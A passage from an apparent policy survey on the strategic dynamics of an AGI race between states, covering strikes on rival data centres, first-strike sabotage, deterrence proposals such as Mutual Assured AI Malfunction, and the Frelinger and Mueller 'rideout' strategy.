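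Destroying data centres would set a rival back for longer. If a rival lost nine tenths of its chips in a strike and could then double its stock every year, it would need more than three years to return to its old level. That might be long enough for a leader whose own AI was improving rapidly. But the rival would keep its researchers, its published methods and any hidden copies of its models, and it would have a stronger motive. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more money and scientists into a secret weapons programme, which continued until the 1991 Gulf War.

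To stop the rival from rebuilding, the leader would have to inspect its factories or keep attacking them. Restricting chip exports would help if the leader or its allies controlled the supply. A strike could therefore give the leader time to build its own industrial base, but the leader would need weapons, inspectors and cooperative suppliers throughout.

### Striking the leader first

The rival may strike first. Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists its possible targets: laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, AI models and researchers. It could use missiles, hacking, sabotage or assassination. Hendrycks and colleagues propose basing deterrence on such threats. Under their system, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each great power would expect its rivals to sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence.

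A lagging state is more tempted to attack if it expects AI to become decisive suddenly. Pruet and colleagues argue that if the benefits of AI grow gradually, such a state loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if they arrive abruptly, it may prefer a damaging war now to certain defeat later. Even a mistaken expectation could cause an attack. In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who believed that the first to reach AGI would gain a large advantage recommended more aggressive responses.

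Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only early, before the leader had trained its most capable systems. This would push a worried rival to act on uncertain evidence. But Mueller notes that China might not want to stop American research. It could let American companies take the lead, copy their results and try to put them to use faster.

He sorts the ways to discourage an attack into protection, threats of punishment, and reassurance. Protection has to cover many targets, costs money in advance, and may slow the leader's own research. Threats are weak against sabotage that nobody can trace. Reassurance requires convincing a rival that the leader would not use its advantage, which is hard during an open race. In another RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr nevertheless prefers restraint, assurance, and resilience.

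### Riding out a rival's lead

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) starts from the possibility that the United States will not be first to reach AGI. In nuclear strategy, a country "rides out" an attack if enough of its forces survive to retaliate. The paper applies this idea to the whole transition to AGI. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare to develop countermeasures quickly when a rival fielded new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever leads and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

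An anonymous blog's *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026) describes plans for an intelligence centre to watch for dangerous uses of AI and for an agency to develop countermeasures, though these details are only as reliable as the blog. It also objects that a country could survive the first years of a rival's lead and still fall further behind if the rival's AI kept improving itself.

That objection is sound if the lead keeps growing, in which case Frelinger and Mueller's approach would only postpone defeat. It is weaker if followers catch up within months, as they have so far, because a country that survives those months can copy much of what the leader has. Many countermeasures, such as decoys, separate communication networks and spare transformers, are also cheap and do not require equally good AI, and others would be useful in any major war. These preparations offer little protection against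 a weapon nobody has imagined, and Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders.
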